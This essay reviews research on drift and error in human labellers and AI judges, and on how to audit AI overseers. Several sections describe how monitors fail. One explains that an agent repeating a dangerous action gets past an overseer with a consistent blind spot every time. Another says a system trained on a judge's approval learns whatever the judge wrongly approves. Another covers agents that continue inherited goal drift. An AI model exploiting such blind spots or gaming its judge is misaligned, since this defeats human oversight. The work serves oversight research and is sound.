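People who label data for months can become less consistent. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, by sentiment, such as positive, negative or neutral. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, about ten weeks later. Two increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. The sharpest drop in agreement came around the end of a university term, when the students had tests and deadlines.

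Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpretations. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students working at the same time may have been sitting together and talking.

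Standards can also jump between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a rhetorical habit in research papers as annoying or not. One of them labelled two batches on different days, and called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so checking only one session would have missed the change.

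Drift can also occur within a single session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), people each labelled 200 images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then slipped and partly recovered. The researchers chose this person as an example of drift, so most labellers were probably steadier.

There is much less evidence about how such drift affects a trained model. Abdulmumin and colleagues trained models on the students' labels but did not compare models trained on early and late batches. More labels should average out random mistakes, but not a shift in standards.

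A small shift in a reviewer's judgment could have a large effect on a model trained on it. Suppose a reviewer approves 45% of one kind of borderline request in the first year and 60% in the second. A model that can't tell these requests apart, and always gives the most likely verdict, would refuse all of them if it were trained on the first year alone. If it were trained on equal numbers from both years, 52.5% of the examples would be approvals, so it would approve all of them.

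Models can also pick up individual labellers' habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant found in 2019 that language models did better when the input identified the crowdworker who wrote each example, and often did worse on examples from people who hadn't contributed to the training data. A company that records who made each label, and when, can at least look for these problems before training a model.

### Predicting what someone would conclude after long thought

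Most training labels take seconds or minutes to make, so a model that imitates them may be consistent but superficial. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to train systems to predict "slow judgments", the conclusions people reach after extended reasoning, research and discussion. A single slow judgment might take five hours, so they proposed collecting a few, along with many quick guesses, and letting a system learn how the two are related.

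The study collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people estimated whether a quantity, such as the weight of a blue whale, was above or below a given number. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, using a search engine. On the estimation task, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it over the next minute and again over the three minutes after that.

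The systems had limited success. Always predicting 50% would have given an average squared error of 0.138 on the estimation task. The best system reduced this to 0.098, or 0.112 when the researchers hid most of the slow judgments from the training data. For political statements, the error fell only from 0.137 to 0.123. One of the two best methods ignored both the wording of the question and who was answering it, so it had learned little about how people reason.

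Evans and colleagues concluded that their data set was unsuitable. It had fewer than 2,500 questions for each task, and the slow answers were not much better than the quick ones. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides by Evans, describes an earlier pilot that found larger gains. With more time, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on estimates and from 56% to 65% on political statements. But even these "slow" judgments took less than ten minutes.

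The researchers also tested a hypothetical system that had every correct answer and predicted that everyone would give it with full confidence. Its error on the estimation task was 0.216, much higher than the error from always predicting 50%. Today's language models can answer far more questions correctly than the systems of 2018, but the right answer is not enough to predict what a particular person would conclude. Questions of value may not even have an agreed right answer.

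Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, presents the work as a step towards distillation, training a fast system to predict the output of a slower process. The slower process could be one person thinking for a week, or a person helped by many assistants, as in HCH. If distillation worked, an overseer could give the verdict in a second that a person would have reached in a week.

More recent work has tested whether language models can predict how a whole group's views change. A deliberative poll surveys a representative group before and after its members study and discuss an issue. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), substantial changes in average opinion are not uncommon. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They gave each of six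 models the profiles of 498 real respondents and had the simulated citizens debate in groups of six.

Among real participants who took a side, support for the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day meeting. In the simulations, support started between 29% and 89% and ended between 31% and 49%, so all six models produced a majority against the reactors, the opposite of the real result. The results were similar when the simulated citizens couldn't see what the others had written. All six models gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly.

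Each simulated citizen had only five facts about the real person, such as age and occupation, and the debate was much less substantial than the real meeting. Nobody had trained the models on these people's slow judgments either, so the experiment doesn't refute Evans's idea. But it shows that a long, reasonable-looking debate between AI models can be a poor guide to what people would conclude.

### A fresh session doesn't tire

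A trained model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it. If each request starts a new session with the same instructions, fatigue can't build up between the first request and the 10,000th. The model's answers may still vary at random, but they shouldn't get steadily worse. This fits the flat detection rate of Anthropic's classifier in long sessions.

This is an advantage over people, but it depends on the model starting with a fresh context. A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including its instructions, documents and earlier messages. An overseer that follows one agent all day may build up a very long context.

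### Slipping within one long context

Long contexts affect some models far more than others. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested how well AI judges chose the better of two options in cases of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word). GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length. Kev-4B, a small model built to make decisions cheaply, scored 78% on the shortest cases, lost about 20 points when the length doubled, and fell to 44% on the longest, of which it could process only nine.

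*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens did worse at answering questions about collections of documents when given the longer context. Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7 percentage points. With longer contexts, models also invented answers more often about things the documents never mentioned, which would be a serious fault in an overseer checking safety evidence.

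Longer answers don't always make AI judges less accurate, though. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six data sets. Accuracy generally fell as answers got longer on three of them, but on a fourth, some judges did better. A company therefore has to test its overseer on its own kind of case, at the lengths the overseer will encounter.

A model can also lose track of its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models run a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages in the simulation pushed them to cut emissions instead. Every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

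The researchers then gave the other models a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and let them take over for ten steps. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a related test, some models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. An AI overseer might apply the right policy to new requests without reconsidering the bad approvals already in its log.

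Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from their instructions levelled off over a conversation and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it. This resembles the model of human drift in which steady correction keeps a person near their starting point.

Long reflection may also change a model's preferences. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models would change their preferences if they examined them, and found more instability in GPT-4 than in the weaker GPT-3.5. Two old models can't establish a trend, but an overseer that deliberates for a long time needs tests of preference stability as well as accuracy.

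### When a new version takes over

Companies replace AI models every few months, and the new version may not apply the same standard as the old one. An overall accuracy score can hide this change. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how well AI judges classified answers as accurate or inaccurate. The first three rows of the table pool results from several models, and the last two show individual models.

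| | Accuracy | Errors that were too lenient | Errors that were too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Prompt with short added guidance | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Prompt with long added guidance | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.5% | 34 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.2% | 56 | 12 |

A company that switched its judge from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5 would see almost the same accuracy but about 65% more lenient errors, which are the dangerous kind for an overseer.

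Two judges can also rank work in much the same order while applying different standards. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared different judges' scores for the same work. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 gave nearly equal scores on average, with a correlation of 0.82. DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had a higher correlation, 0.90, but Gemini's scores were 0.12 higher on average.

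Updating an AI overseer can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier against attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version missed 120 attacks out of 1,000, the new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 others. It would be clearly better overall, but worse for anyone who relied on it to catch one of those 18. Running the same anchor cases through both versions would identify the newly missed attacks.

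The risk of drift grows when models learn from other models' verdicts. Suppose each new version becomes 2 points more lenient, on a 100-point scale, than the version whose verdicts it learned from. After ten versions, the standard has moved 20 points. Mixing in some labels from people who have kept the original standard helps less than one might expect. If they provide 10% of the labels each time,

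new shift = 0.9 × (old shift + 2)

and the standard still moves about 12 points in ten versions, eventually levelling off at 18. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest a better use for scarce human labels. A company could keep them out of the training data and use them to measure each version's shift, then correct it before release.

### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

The shared mistakes that weaken votes among AI models also weaken panels of AI judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The table compares these three with a mixed panel of six leading models and five smaller ones. Its last column shows how many independent judges would produce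 an equally precise average.

| Panel and type of question | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, general | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| Three leading models, safety | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| Eleven mixed models, general | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |
| Eleven mixed models, safety | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

On safety questions, a majority vote of the three leading models did slightly worse than those models did individually, on average. Adding weaker models with different blind spots gave the best result. Some of the errors the three models shared may be mistakes in the human labels, since good judges will all appear wrong when the label is wrong.

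Retraining a model, with no other change, produces a judge with partly different errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers used during training, and their errors correlated at only 0.36 to 0.39. Even so, adding the second copy to a panel provided hardly any new information.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared AI judges with people. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges, while human annotators provided as much as 4.0 to 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

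Changing the type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built only to return decisions and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

An AI judge may also share errors with the system it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models, which is a problem for oversight because the system under review may be stronger than its judge.

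### Why a steady error can be worse

Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. The first misses them at random, while the second always misses one particular kind and catches the rest. An agent that attempts the same dangerous action five times has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five past the first overseer. If the action is the kind the second overseer misses, all five attempts will get past it.

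Training can make a judge's consistent errors much worse. An AI system rewarded for a judge's approval will tend to learn whatever the judge wrongly approves, so a rare kind of mistake can become common. A random lapse gives the system much less to learn from, because a trick that worked once will usually fail the next time.

Steady errors have one advantage: people can reproduce them. Once someone has found a blind spot, engineers can test it repeatedly and check that they have fixed it, whereas a tired person's lapse may leave no trace. But this helps little unless someone independent of the judge is looking for these errors.

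### Who checks the AI judge?

People can carefully check a small sample of the AI judge's verdicts. If they had to review every one, they would soon face the same approval fatigue that made the AI judge attractive. A reviewer who examines 40 approvals a day would get through 800 in 20 working days. If all 800 were correct, the true share of bad approvals would probably be below 3/800, or about 0.4%. But if the AI judge approves 10,000 requests a day, up to 37 of those approvals could still be bad.

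Random audits are good at detecting common errors and changes in standards but bad at ruling out rare disasters, for which planted test cases are more efficient. If the judge catches all 200 planted dangerous requests, its miss rate is probably below 1.5%, though only for the kinds of danger the testers thought to include.

If people review only the cases where several AI judges disagree, they will miss the cases where the judges are all wrong together. In Kohli's main experiment, a person would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items under that policy. The judges were unanimous on the other 319, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. An organisation should therefore reserve part of its audit for unanimous approvals.

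Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted cases to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors the judges share. In one test, they used 100 human-labelled examples to choose a voting method for each of eight data sets. They ended up with an ordinary majority vote every time, so these data sets didn't need the more complicated methods.

Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates, no statistical method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. An organisation will therefore need more human attention than it might hope when AI systems become hardest for people to evaluate.

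The auditors' own judgment needs the usual protections, such as short sessions and old cases mixed in unmarked. They could also return to some approvals a month later, when they know what happened. A rested auditor may learn more about the AI judge by spending an hour on one of these cases than a tired one would by skimming a hundred.
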